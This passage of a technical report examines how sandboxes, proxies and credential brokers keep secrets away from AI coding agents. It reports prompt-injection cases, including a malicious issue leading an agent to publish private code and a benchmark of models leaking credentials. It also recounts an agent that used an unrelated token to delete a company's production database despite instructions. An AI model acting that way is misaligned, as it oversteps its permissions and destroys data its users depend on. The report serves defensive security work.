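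The npm request shows why each secret needs its own list. The developer can reasonably let commands download packages from npm, but npm doesn't need a GitHub token. The proxy allows the connection without swapping the placeholder, so npm receives a placeholder that it can't use to log in to GitHub.

The last request succeeds because it has the same destination and the same placeholder as the first. It resembles the GitHub case that Ganesan describes, in which a malicious issue led an agent to publish private code. Anthropic states that letting the proxy decrypt requests doesn't make it filter their contents. The user may still see a permission prompt before the command runs, but once it runs, only the token's permissions limit what GitHub will do.

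The whole rule is short. Let A be the hosts that sandboxed commands may reach, and let Iₜ be the hosts approved for token t. The proxy sends the real token to host h only if

h ∈ A ∩ Iₜ

Neither set describes the requested action. Masking therefore prevents most exposure of the token to the agent's commands but does little to prevent misuse at an approved host.

### Decryption, host lists and trusted settings

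HTTPS encrypts requests between a program and a server, so an ordinary proxy can see which host the program is connecting to but can't find a placeholder inside the request. With Claude Code's `tlsTerminate` setting, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server.

The command has to trust the certificate authority that issued the proxy's certificate. Claude Code creates this authority for the session unless the user supplies one. A program that accepts only certificates from its own built-in list may refuse to connect.

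The setting is experimental and off by default. If the user masks a token without turning on decryption, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails. The failure exposes nothing, and `claude doctor` reports the cause. By default, the proxy refuses to insert credentials into unencrypted HTTP requests, where anyone on the network path could read them and nothing confirms the server's identity.

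The host list is easier to get wrong because, if a mask entry has no `injectHosts`, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every host on the general list of allowed domains. A project's settings can normally add domains to that list, so a project may be able to add hosts that receive the credential. Listing the hosts for each credential in `injectHosts` prevents this.

Claude Code accepts mask entries and the decryption setting only from the user's own settings, an organisation's managed settings or a command-line option, and ignores them in a repository's settings files. Otherwise, a hostile repository could include a mask entry that sent the user's token to an attacker's server. Any settings file can add a deny entry, because deny entries only remove access.

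If a user starts Claude Code with their own settings file excluded, Claude Code drops that file's mask entries for variables, so commands may receive the real values. It keeps the mask entries for files as restrictions, but the proxy no longer swaps in the real values.

### Why AWS requests need a new signature

Swapping a placeholder works for GitHub because the request contains the token itself. A request to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, doesn't contain the user's secret key. Amazon's tools use the key to compute a signature, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. In SigV4, Amazon's usual signing scheme, the calculation is

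signature = HMAC(k, m)

HMAC is a standard function for signing a message with a secret. The message m summarises the request, including its time, destination and contents. The signing key k comes from the user's secret key, the date, the data centre region and the service.

If a command signs a request with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't correct it by swapping text because the signature doesn't contain the placeholder. The proxy has to compute a new signature with the real key. It can detect when an AWS request needs this because the request also includes an access key ID, which identifies the key. If the user has masked both the ID and the secret key, the proxy finds the placeholder ID, looks up the real pair and signs the request again.

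Users therefore need to mask `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` together. If they mask only the secret, the request carries a real ID and an invalid signature. The proxy finds no placeholder, so it forwards the request unchanged, and AWS rejects it. Claude Code pairs the standard variables automatically, along with the session token that temporary credentials need. Users who keep AWS credentials in variables with other names have to list which ones belong together.

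The proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads, presigned URLs (links that carry their own signature) or requests that use a newer signing scheme called SigV4A. By default, it fails these requests. Users can choose to forward them instead, but AWS will still reject them, so the only benefit is that the tool receives AWS's own error message. An agent whose job is to create presigned download links needs some other form of access.

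### How Docker, Deno and OpenShell differ

Other sandboxes use the same method for everything that runs inside them, including the agent if the user starts it there. Docker Sandboxes can run coding agents on the user's computer, and Deno Sandbox runs untrusted or AI-generated code in virtual machines. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes that get their credentials from a service called the gateway.

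The comparison below uses Docker's *Manage credentials* (as of December 2026), Deno's documentation, and NVIDIA's *Providers* (as of September 2026). These sources describe how the products should work but don't report security tests.

| | Docker Sandboxes | Deno Sandbox | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the real value stays | The host's keychain, or a file if there is no keychain | Outside the virtual machine, with Deno's hosting service | The gateway |
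| How the proxy inserts it | It overwrites the login header or replaces a placeholder in chosen headers | It replaces the placeholder in requests to approved hosts | It replaces the placeholder in headers and web addresses, and elsewhere if the user turns this on |
| How a real value can enter the sandbox | An OAuth option that passes it in, or a service's response | Deno describes no exception | A service's response |

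#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker stores credentials in the operating system's keychain where it can. On a Linux machine without one, it falls back to a file that only the user's account can read, which gives no protection from an infostealer running as that user. Users can instead store a reference to a password manager, or a command that prints the token, and Docker fetches the value when the proxy needs it. Docker advises keeping any program that this command runs outside the folders the sandbox can change, because an agent that could edit the program could run its own code on the host.

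For services that Docker already supports, such as GitHub, the proxy writes the login header on HTTPS requests to the service's domains without looking for a placeholder. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a program in the sandbox sends a request without the credential and code outside the sandbox adds it. Programs in these sandboxes can use the credential without finding a placeholder. This makes little practical difference, because in designs that use placeholders, every subprocess usually inherits one in an environment variable.

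For other services, users can create a custom secret with its own placeholder and list of hosts. The August 2026 edition of Docker's *Manage credentials* stated that the proxy would replace this placeholder anywhere in a request. By December, the proxy replaced it only in particular headers. The narrower rule prevents the proxy from posting the real token when an agent copies the placeholder into a comment. But custom secrets no longer work for services that read the key from the request body.

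A service can also return the secret in its response, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the response for the secret, both as plain text and in several common encodings such as base64, and masks it. Docker warns that the search can't catch everything, since a service might split the secret across two fields or send it over a WebSocket, a long-lived connection that the search doesn't cover.

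The main documented exception involves OAuth, a login method in which a service issues a token after the user signs in. Docker normally keeps the real token on the host. But a kit, a package that sets up an agent or tool in the sandbox, can turn on the `passthrough` option, which sends the real token into the sandbox. In August, Docker warned that the real token would also stay in the sandbox if a third-party agent logged in through OAuth from there. Docker asks users to approve the credentials and domains that a third-party kit requests, which is a good time to check for `passthrough`.

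Docker can also limit a credential to the installation phase. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops inserting the credential for domains needed only during installation, much as Codex cloud removes secrets after setup. Docker's version has an advantage if the setup script writes the variable to a configuration file, because the leftover copy should contain only a placeholder as long as the proxy manages the credential.

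#### Deno Sandbox

A developer who creates a Deno sandbox gives each secret a value and a list of hosts. In Deno's example, the program that creates the sandbox reads the real OpenAI key from its own environment, so the key stays on the machine running that program. Deno's hosting service also receives the key, but code in the sandbox receives only the placeholder.

Deno allows outbound requests to any host unless the developer sets an `allowNet` list. A request to an unknown site could therefore contain the project's files, though not the real key. Deno presents the design as a defence against prompt injection that leads to theft of a secret, which doesn't cover misuse of the key at an approved host.

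#### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell makes two checks before it inserts a credential. Its network policy must allow both the destination and the program making the request, and the credential's record must cover the host, port and path. In NVIDIA's example, the policy allows connections to `uploads.example.com`, but if a program sends a GitHub token's placeholder there, the proxy rejects the request with an error. Claude Code would let the placeholder through, which is also safe, but OpenShell's error makes the problem easier to notice.

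The second check is recent. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed it as planned work and stated that a credential's endpoints didn't yet restrict which requests could receive the credential. Users of older versions therefore have less protection than the September documentation describes.

OpenShell can also limit what a request does. Its built-in GitHub profile allows reading and writing through `api.github.com` but only reading from `github.com`, and it lets only `gh` and `git` connect. A custom profile can block specific operations, such as deletion requests to certain addresses. These limits could stop some unwanted actions at approved hosts, which Claude Code's host lists can't do. But the built-in profile wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from publishing private code, because publishing needs write access, as do many other GitHub tasks.

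The proxy can replace placeholders in headers and web addresses, and in request bodies if the user turns this on. It can also re-sign AWS requests. It doesn't change responses, so if a service returns a credential or issues a new one, the real value enters the sandbox.

Old copies of credentials on the host can also be a problem. NVIDIA says that NemoClaw, its tool for setting up agents on OpenShell, registers new credentials with the gateway and doesn't keep a plaintext copy. But after an upgrade, plaintext credentials from an earlier version can remain until NemoClaw has verified their migration.

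### SSH agent forwarding

SSH can keep a private key out of a sandbox without a placeholder, because the SSH agent on the user's computer signs logins without revealing the key.

Docker Sandboxes forwards the host's SSH agent by connecting a socket in the sandbox to the agent's socket on the host. When Git in the sandbox needs to log in to a server, it sends the data to be signed through the socket. The SSH agent signs the data and returns the signature, and Git completes the login. The private key never enters the sandbox, so the AI agent can't print it and malware in the sandbox can't steal it.

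Forwarding is on by default, although kits in Docker's newest format must request it. Docker recommends it for Git over SSH and commit signing. Programs in the sandbox lose access to the keys when the connection ends, whereas a stolen key would keep working until someone removed it from every server that accepts it.

While the socket is connected, any program in the sandbox that can reach it could log in to a production server that accepts one of the keys, if the sandbox's network policy allows it. The program could also sign a commit that the user never saw. This would worsen the missing attribution that Ganesan describes, because the signature would seem to confirm that the user wrote the commit.

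Masked tokens have a list of hosts for each secret, but the forwarding settings that Docker describes don't include a host list for each key. Users can reduce the risk by loading only the key they need for Git, or by pointing Docker at a separate SSH agent with only that key. Some SSH agents can also prompt the user to confirm each signature. Users who connect to Git over HTTPS may be able to turn forwarding off.

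On macOS, a user of Claude Code's sandbox can allow a single socket by its path. The Linux filter can't distinguish between paths, so when it is installed, the user has to allow every socket to make the SSH agent available. That could include Docker's socket, which would give access to the host machine.

### Files that masking leaves blocked or readable

Claude Code can mask credentials in files as well as variables. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file gets a copy containing a placeholder. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file completely, so tools that log in with it stop working inside the sandbox. If developers share settings, the same entry may therefore work on Linux but break a tool on macOS.

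By default, Claude Code replaces a masked file's entire contents with one placeholder. This suits a file that holds only a token, but it breaks a configuration file that also contains settings. For those files, the user can write a pattern that matches just the secret. Anthropic's example masks the token in the login file of `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, and on Linux `gh` can still read the other settings.

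If the user's pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, and sandboxed commands can read the real file. This could happen if a new version of a tool stores its token under a different name. On macOS, commands can read the file this way only if the user has turned off the sandbox's file controls, because Claude Code otherwise blocks the file before it tries the pattern.

Anthropic chose this default for files that may legitimately contain no credential. If a file might contain a credential that the pattern misses, Anthropic advises setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny`, which blocks the file. This is the better choice for most login files, since a broken tool is easier to notice than an exposed token. Claude Code already blocks entries it can't mask safely, such as folders, files larger than 8 MiB and files that aren't plain text.

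Users can check a mask by asking Claude to print the file from a sandboxed command. On Linux, the output should contain the placeholder. This test doesn't cover the built-in Read tool, which can still open the real file. A Read deny rule would stop that, but it may block the masked copy as well.

### Tools that can't use the proxy

The proxy can replace a placeholder only if the request passes through it in a form it can read. Claude Code uses environment variables to direct commands to the proxy. Programs such as `curl`, `npm` and Git over HTTPS use these variables, but many others ignore them and so can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a host the user has allowed.

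Most database drivers, which programs use to talk to databases, have this problem. Claude Code can mask just the password inside `DATABASE_URL`, so a program can still read the rest of the address and may start normally. But the sandbox blocks the driver when it tries to connect directly to the database. Similarly, OpenShell's proxy can't replace placeholders in connections that don't use HTTP. In both systems, masking a database password can hide it from the agent but leave the agent without a working login.

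If a test database's password is worthless, it doesn't need masking, but a sandboxed command may still be unable to reach the database. On Linux, the command can't connect directly to a database running outside the sandbox on the same computer, though it can reach one that it started inside the sandbox. On macOS, users can allow connections to local servers, but this opens every local port, including those of services that don't require a password.

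Some tools use the proxy but don't accept its certificate. Anthropic lists `gh`, Google's `gcloud` and the infrastructure tool `terraform` among those that may reject it on macOS. The suggested fix is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and their own stored logins. A Mac user who masks a GitHub token may therefore have to run `gh`, the tool that most needs the token, outside the sandbox.

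Anthropic recommends the same kind of exemption for database clients, limited to one script and with a prompt before each run. The script gets the real password and unrestricted access to the user's files and network. If it is in the project folder, Claude can edit it before running it, so the user has to review it each time. Keeping the script where sandboxed commands can't write makes it harder for the agent to change. A script that runs only one fixed query also gives the agent much less access than a general database client.

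## Credential brokers in a deployment and in experiments

A credential broker is a trusted program that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. A script that holds a database password and runs one fixed query is a small broker. The proxies that swap placeholders for real credentials are brokers too. Larger brokers may hold every credential an agent needs, and some also decide what the agent is allowed to do with them or ask the user to approve each action.

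A broker decides where a credential may be sent, a decision that language models often get wrong. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they consistently leaked credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes while monitoring an inbox for a user who had never asked them to log in anywhere. Explicitly verifying the destination could reduce leaks and help agents finish legitimate tasks. A broker can make that check in ordinary code without giving the model the credential, so a model that is fooled cannot leak it.

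### A fleet of agents at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for long-running agents, and each had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud. On 11 March 2026, another OpenClaw agent, called Tony, logged in to all nine machines and searched them for exposed credentials. Six had no serious problems. Tony found these on the other three:

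| Machine | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials in the shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and Amazon credentials | Fixed |
| Galadriel | An OpenClaw configuration file that every account on the machine could read | Fixed |
| Boromir | The same problem with the configuration file | Fixed |
| Boromir | Tokens in a project `.env` file | Open |
| Gandalf | An Amazon key in the shell start-up file | Fixed |
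| Gandalf | Scattered `.env` files | Open |

The configuration file held all the credentials that OpenClaw had stored for the agent. The company fixed the four most serious problems the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and letting only the owner's account read the configuration files. An agent running under that account could still read them. The automated fix also saved backups of the start-up files, which could still contain the keys. Maiti reports removing the keys but not replacing them.

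#### How the sidecar takes over the keys

Maiti's longer-term solution is a sidecar, a container that runs next to each agent's container. The sidecar holds the agent's keys for services such as Anthropic, GitHub and Google's cloud. To query a model, the agent sends the sidecar (`localhost:8443`) a request without a key. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the response. It also limits the destination, size and rate of requests.

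Network rules outside the agent's control restrict each type of agent to a short list of destinations. Research agents, for example, can reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear. The list for audit agents also includes Google's cloud metadata address. A sidecar doesn't hide the credentials available at that address, so an audit agent's safety also depends on what the machine's role is allowed to do.

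#### What Maiti measured

In the abstract, Maiti describes the design as deployed and refers to measurements from before and after, but later calls the system with sidecars the "current migration target". The newest machine image, from 9 March, still stored credentials in `.env` files. The paper gives no measurements from agents using the sidecar, so Maiti's claim that the design eliminates this kind of exposure is a prediction based on the design.

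The stated 90 days of results are also hard to reconcile with the dates, because the first machine image dates from 3 February and the paper from March, less than two months later. Maiti claims that the architecture directly counters nine of eleven attack patterns from an earlier study of OpenClaw agents. Maiti bases this claim on matching each attack to a defence, and doesn't report repeating the attacks.

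Nobody outside the company has confirmed any of this. Maiti says the sidecar's code is open source but gives no URL for it. The audit findings are easier to believe than the claims about the sidecar, because the findings reflect badly on the company and resemble what GitGuardian found on other machines.

### A vault tested from inside the sandbox

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a working broker, Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. The vault stores a connector for each outside service, which records the service's address, the credential and how to send it. Code that an agent runs in Corvic's sandbox receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the service, the vault adds the credential after the request has left the code's process.

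Two experiments on 27 September 2026 included 16 scored probes in total. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Each probe had an expected result written down in advance. The probes searched for credentials inside the sandbox and checked whether the vault sent any to the wrong site. The second check used echo services, websites that return whatever request they receive.

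| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Request the user's account details from GitHub | GitHub accepted the login |
| Search 20 environment variables and the file that lists them | No credential found |
| Check 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspect the GitHub request before it left the process | No login header |
| Send requests to three echo services | No credential in the responses |
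| Send a request to OpenAI, which had no connector | OpenAI rejected it for lacking a login |
| Contact the Amazon and Google metadata addresses | No response within six seconds |

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network access, or a vault that never sent anything, would also have leaked nothing to the echo services.

FRED rejected the connector's request because the connector was set up to send the key in a login header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, and they scored it separately from the security probes. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence, since it never showed the vault successfully using a key. The GitHub experiment is the better test of whether the vault sends a credential only where it should.

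Sixteen probes without repeated trials aren't enough to estimate how often the vault might fail. The search covered only known credential formats, so it could have missed an unusual one. The tests didn't cover what happens when an approved site redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls the approved site. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts credentials, keeps customers' data apart or records access. The results therefore cover what code in the sandbox can see, but not how well the vault protects the credentials it collects.

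#### The threat scores

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They gave each threat a likelihood L and an impact I from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two:

score = L × I

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
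| Credential found in the runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgements, not measured probabilities. They are ordinal, so they rank threats but don't measure the distance between them. A fall from 25 to 12 therefore doesn't mean that the vault halves the risk of prompt injection.

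The searches of the sandbox support lowering the rating for finding a credential in the runtime from 20 to 4, and the echo services support the same reduction for sending one to the wrong site. No probe tested prompt injection, so its rating of 12 is an estimate. The paper suggests running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault as the most valuable next step.

The score for connectors with too many privileges falls only from 20 to 15, which takes a one-point change in either likelihood or impact. A small drop makes sense because storing a token in a vault doesn't reduce what the token can do. In the paper's table, the score for a misconfigured connector falls by three points and the one for prompt injection by 13, which contradicts the paper's statement that excessive privileges and prompt injection "move least". Those two threats do have the highest scores with the vault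 in place.

### CapSeal's limited permissions

A vault that adds a GitHub token to any request to GitHub leaves the agent with all the token's authority. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) instead gives the agent permission for a narrow set of actions. The idea comes from capabilities, which Hardy proposed as the remedy for confused deputies. CapSeal's broker runs on the same computer as the agent and keeps the keys.

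Suppose an agent needs to query a language model through a company's server. It gets permission and uses it as follows:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker, which identifies the calling process through the operating system.
2. The agent requests permission to use a particular API key for a particular purpose.
3. The broker checks its policy, then grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval.
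4. If the broker grants the request, it gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only in that session.
5. The agent submits the contents of its request with the handle.
6. The broker checks the request, adds the key, sends it and returns the response with any credentials removed.

In the paper's example, the handle permits only POST requests to one path on `api.example.com`, and the body must match a set format. If the agent changes the destination or adds an unexpected field, the broker refuses the request before it uses the key. Handles can also expire or have a limited number of uses. Each message includes a sequence number, a timestamp and a random value, so an attacker can't reuse a captured message.

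For SSH, the broker runs the command on the server and returns the output. A permission can specify the server, the user account, an approved form of command and the maximum number of arguments. In one example from the tests, the broker allowed three arguments and returned at most 2,048 bytes. The broker also checks the server's own key, in case an attacker has redirected the connection.

This is stricter than the SSH agent forwarding in Docker Sandboxes, but it breaks tools that rely on a forwarded socket, and someone has to define the permitted commands in advance. The system is better suited to a deployment script that runs the same three commands than to an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault.

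#### CapSeal's results

The abstract mentions only an evaluation plan, but Jin and colleagues do report results. They compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly:

| Outcome | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked in HTTP trials | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret leaked in SSH trials | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% |

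The confidence intervals imply that each rate of unauthorised use and of task completion came from about 100 trials. The HTTP result shows a clear difference, but that difference was close to guaranteed, as in Goel's experiment with environment variables.

The other results don't show that CapSeal improves security. In the SSH trials, even the baselines leaked nothing. In the test of unauthorised use, agents were asked to contact a forbidden server or run a forbidden command, and none succeeded under any system. A better test of CapSeal's limits on actions, which are its main advance over a simple proxy, would use attacks that work against the baselines. The trials also used fixed prompts and scripts, so they are weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

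In tests against servers on the same computer, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. These delays would be hard to notice compared with the time a model takes to respond.

### SUDP's signed approvals

CapSeal's policy can approve an action without involving the user. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the broker, called the custodian, can't open its store of secrets until the user approves a use with a passkey. A passkey is a login key that a phone, computer or security key holds in protected hardware. The user unlocks it with, for example, a fingerprint.

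Suppose an agent wants to push a code change to GitHub:

1. The agent prepares its usual request, with a reference to the GitHub token in place of the token.
2. The custodian receives a description of the operation in a fixed format, adds a new random number and sends both to the user's device.
3. The device displays the operation, and the user approves it with the passkey.
4. The passkey signs the approval and, in the same step, produces a value from which the device derives an unlocking key.
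5. The device sends the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian through an encrypted channel.
6. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks its store, makes the GitHub request with the real token and returns the result to the agent.

The signature covers

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the description of the operation and r is the custodian's random number. The label is fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins values. If the agent changes the repository after the user approves, o changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. The custodian accepts each r only once, so nobody can reuse an old approval.

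The description must include every detail that affects what the credential authorises. If it omitted the repository, the agent could substitute another one despite the user's signature. Under this and other stated assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that every use of a secret has the user's authorisation, matches the approved operation and stays within the approved limits. They also prove that a compromised agent doesn't obtain a reusable credential. They haven't yet checked the protocol with automated verification tools.

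#### Standing approvals

Approving every request would be impractical for an agent that contacts its model hundreds of times in a session. SUDP therefore lets the user approve repeated uses once, within set limits and until a set time. The SUDP paper suggests these standing grants for low-risk tasks, such as reading an inbox, and for requests to the agent's model.

In the paper's test, a complete request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. The test used a software imitation of a passkey, so these times exclude how long a person takes to read and approve a request. The paper leaves open how much of a burden approvals would be in realistic work. That burden may matter more than speed, since people may barely look at what they approve, as the writer for ironPeak admitted.

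#### What a compromised custodian can see

Yu and colleagues state that an attacker who controls the custodian while it handles an approved request can read the secret that request uses. The protocol can't prevent this because the custodian needs the real token to contact GitHub. They recommend running the custodian in hardware that protects a program's memory from the rest of the computer, and erasing keys and secrets immediately after use.

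The custodian decrypts its whole store to find the one secret it needs, which exposes the others too. If the user approves reading an inbox, an attacker inside the custodian could also take the GitHub token and the cloud keys. A standing grant prolongs the exposure because the custodian keeps the key to the store until the grant expires.

By default, the store also contains the unlocking keys for the user's other passkeys. An attacker who copies one of these keys can open later versions of the store until the user changes the store using the corresponding passkey. An alternative setting avoids this, but requires all the user's passkeys to be available whenever the stored data changes.

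Stolen storage is much less useful to an attacker because decrypting it requires an unlocking key from one of the passkeys. But a user who loses every enrolled passkey also loses access to the store. The paper recommends enrolling a spare passkey for recovery rather than giving the custodian a master key, which would undo the protection.

### The broker as a target

All four designs keep the credential from the agent, but they differ in who approves its use and in how much a successful attack on the broker exposes.

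| Design | What sees the secret | Who or what approves an action | What a compromised broker exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiti's sidecar | The sidecar | Fixed limits on destination, size and rate | The keys held for that agent |
| Corvic's vault | The vault | The connector's settings, with no approval of individual actions in the tests | Potentially every stored credential |
| CapSeal | The local broker | A policy, with further approval if the policy requires it | Every secret the broker can decrypt |
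| SUDP | The custodian, during an approved use | The user, for one operation or a period | The whole store during an approved use |

An attacker who takes over a broker may not need to copy the credentials, since the broker can already use them. SUDP offers some protection because its custodian can't open the store without the user's approval. But once the user approves an operation, a compromised custodian can ignore the limits of that approval.

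Jin and colleagues call CapSeal's broker a "high-value target". Their security claims assume the attacker doesn't have administrator access to the computer, because an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace its program. They propose moving the broker's sensitive parts into protected hardware, but the prototype doesn't do this.

The LiteLLM attack hit software in this position. Companies use LiteLLM to route requests to several model providers, so it tends to hold keys for all of them. In March 2026, the security company Endor Labs found the two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Williams (2026) reports in *AI Autopsy* that the attackers were testing stolen secrets and exploring victims' systems within as little as 24 hours. Hosted services can fail in a similar way. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which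 detected unauthorised access to its hosted applications' secrets in 2024 and advised users to replace them.

Neither case justifies leaving keys in the agent's environment. With a broker, defenders have one program to protect instead of many scattered copies of the keys, provided they delete the old copies. But the broker needs stronger protection than the files it replaces, because a single breach can expose every key.

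Moving the broker to another machine protects it from malware on the agent's computer. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps the secrets and access rules off the agent's machine and allows or denies each tool call before it runs. The gateway encrypts its stored data with a master key that it also holds, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can probably decrypt all of it. If the broker runs on a developer's machine, Ganesan requires it to run outside the agent's account or sandbox, because malicious code running under the same account could interfere with it.

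Another approach is to make a stolen credential less useful. Ganesan points out that ordinary vaults and proxies still hold bearer credentials, and proposes hardware-held keys that would each work for only one service. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a working broker that issues short-lived tokens tied to one agent's identity, which are useless to anyone who can't also prove that identity. When one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token with permission for only that part of the task. Someone who controlled the broker could presumably still issue new tokens.

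Dividing the credentials among several brokers also limits the damage from a break-in. Maiti's design gives each agent its own sidecar, so breaking into a research agent's sidecar shouldn't expose the operations agents' keys. This works only if each sidecar holds just the keys its agent needs and no single program controls them all. Tony, the audit agent, could log in to all nine machines in the original fleet, and Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target.

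## When the task needs a live credential

A broker can hide a token's value from an agent, but the agent can still use whatever authority the broker allows. An agent can also use any credential that a user leaves in place because the task needs it, so the possible harm depends on the credential's scope and lifetime. In one case, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of what happened.

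### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor's, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the company's system for testing changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

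When Crane wrote about it some 30 hours later, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and people were arriving to collect rental cars that the rental companies had no record of. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway keeps its own backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

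According to the explanation the model generated when Crane asked for one, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The agent's instructions prohibited irreversible Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Such instructions influence what a model does but can't block a request. A token without permission to delete volumes would have made the deletion request fail.

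### What the token permitted and what the task needed

If P is the set of privileges a credential permits and N is the set the task needs, the excess is

P − N

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its services. But Railway (2026) describes the token as long-lived and account-scoped, so P covered everything in the account. For the staging task, N was empty because the agent had no reason to use this token.

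Stripping would have worked here. If the harness had blocked the file, the agent would have had no token to send, and the staging task would not have been affected. But someone would first have had to know that the file was dangerous, and Crane thought the token could only manage domains. A rule that hid everything outside the task's folder would have been more likely to work than a list of known secrets, provided the file was outside that folder.

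If PocketOS had asked the agent to change a domain, hiding the token would have stopped the work, so the company would have needed a narrower token. Crane says Railway didn't offer one and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says Railway had tokens for a single workspace or project, which users could limit further to one environment, such as staging. He admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

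Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, and one limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Crane still has a point, because the tokens in Abdelwahab's list differ in the resources they cover, not the operations they allow. The exception is OAuth access, which Railway designed for outside applications. A token for managing production domains needs access to production, and based on Abdelwahab's description, it could probably also have deleted the production volume.

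### One task with three kinds of credential

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login page, push the fix to a new branch of a private repository called `shop`, and deploy it to a test server. A workflow in the repository handles the deployment, and another workflow deploys to production. Written as pairs of an operation and a resource, the task needs

N = {(push, branch `fix-login`), (deploy, test server)}

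The developer could give the agent a personal token that covers every repository they can reach. They could instead create a token that covers only `shop`, can write code and start workflows, and expires within the hour. Or they could use a broker that holds the credentials and permits only the two actions in N.

| Credential | What a thief gains | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
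| Personal token | All the token's access, from any computer, until it expires or someone revokes it | Read, change or publish any repository the token covers, and deploy to production |
| Token for `shop`, one hour | Access to `shop` from any computer until the token expires | Change other branches of `shop` and start the production workflow |
| Broker for two actions | No reusable token, though code on the agent's machine may be able to send permitted requests during the session | Push harmful code to `fix-login` and run it on the test server |

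A thief with the personal token could make an employer's private repositories public, as the attackers did after the Nx theft. A misled agent could do the same without any theft, as in the GitHub case that Ganesan describes.

The one-hour token protects the developer's other repositories but leaves production exposed. Goel explains that build pipelines can give an agent much more power than its own environment does, because the workflows it starts may run with production credentials. The agent's container might hold no production password, but the agent can still change the live site if its token can start the production workflow. The developer could block direct pushes to the main branch and require a person to approve that workflow. The token's expiry also can't recover code that a thief has already copied.

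The broker's limits match the task most closely, but they take more work to build. A push to `fix-login` and a push to the main branch go to the same address on the same host, so a host list can't allow one and block the other. Git sends the branch name in the body of the request, so the broker has to read it there. It also has to reject requests that delete the branch, since Git sends those as pushes too.

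Even a perfect match between P and N leaves some risk. The agent writes the code that the test server runs, so a misled agent could deploy a program that reads the server's credentials. If the test server has a copy of the production database password, the agent can reach production data using only its two permitted actions. The test server therefore needs the same treatment as the agent's machine, with its own test database and no production credentials. The agent could also commit a secret from its environment to the branch, where everyone with access to the repository could read it.

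For a one-off task, the agent can prepare the change without any token, and the developer can read it and run the push and the deployment themselves. This is simpler than using a broker, but it becomes tedious when the agent has to deploy, check the result and retry many times. A broker then starts to be worth the effort.

### Short lifetimes and the five-minute intrusion

Automated attackers can do a lot of damage in an hour. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing, to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in. Agents then logged in as those applications and took further actions inside the victims' organisations.

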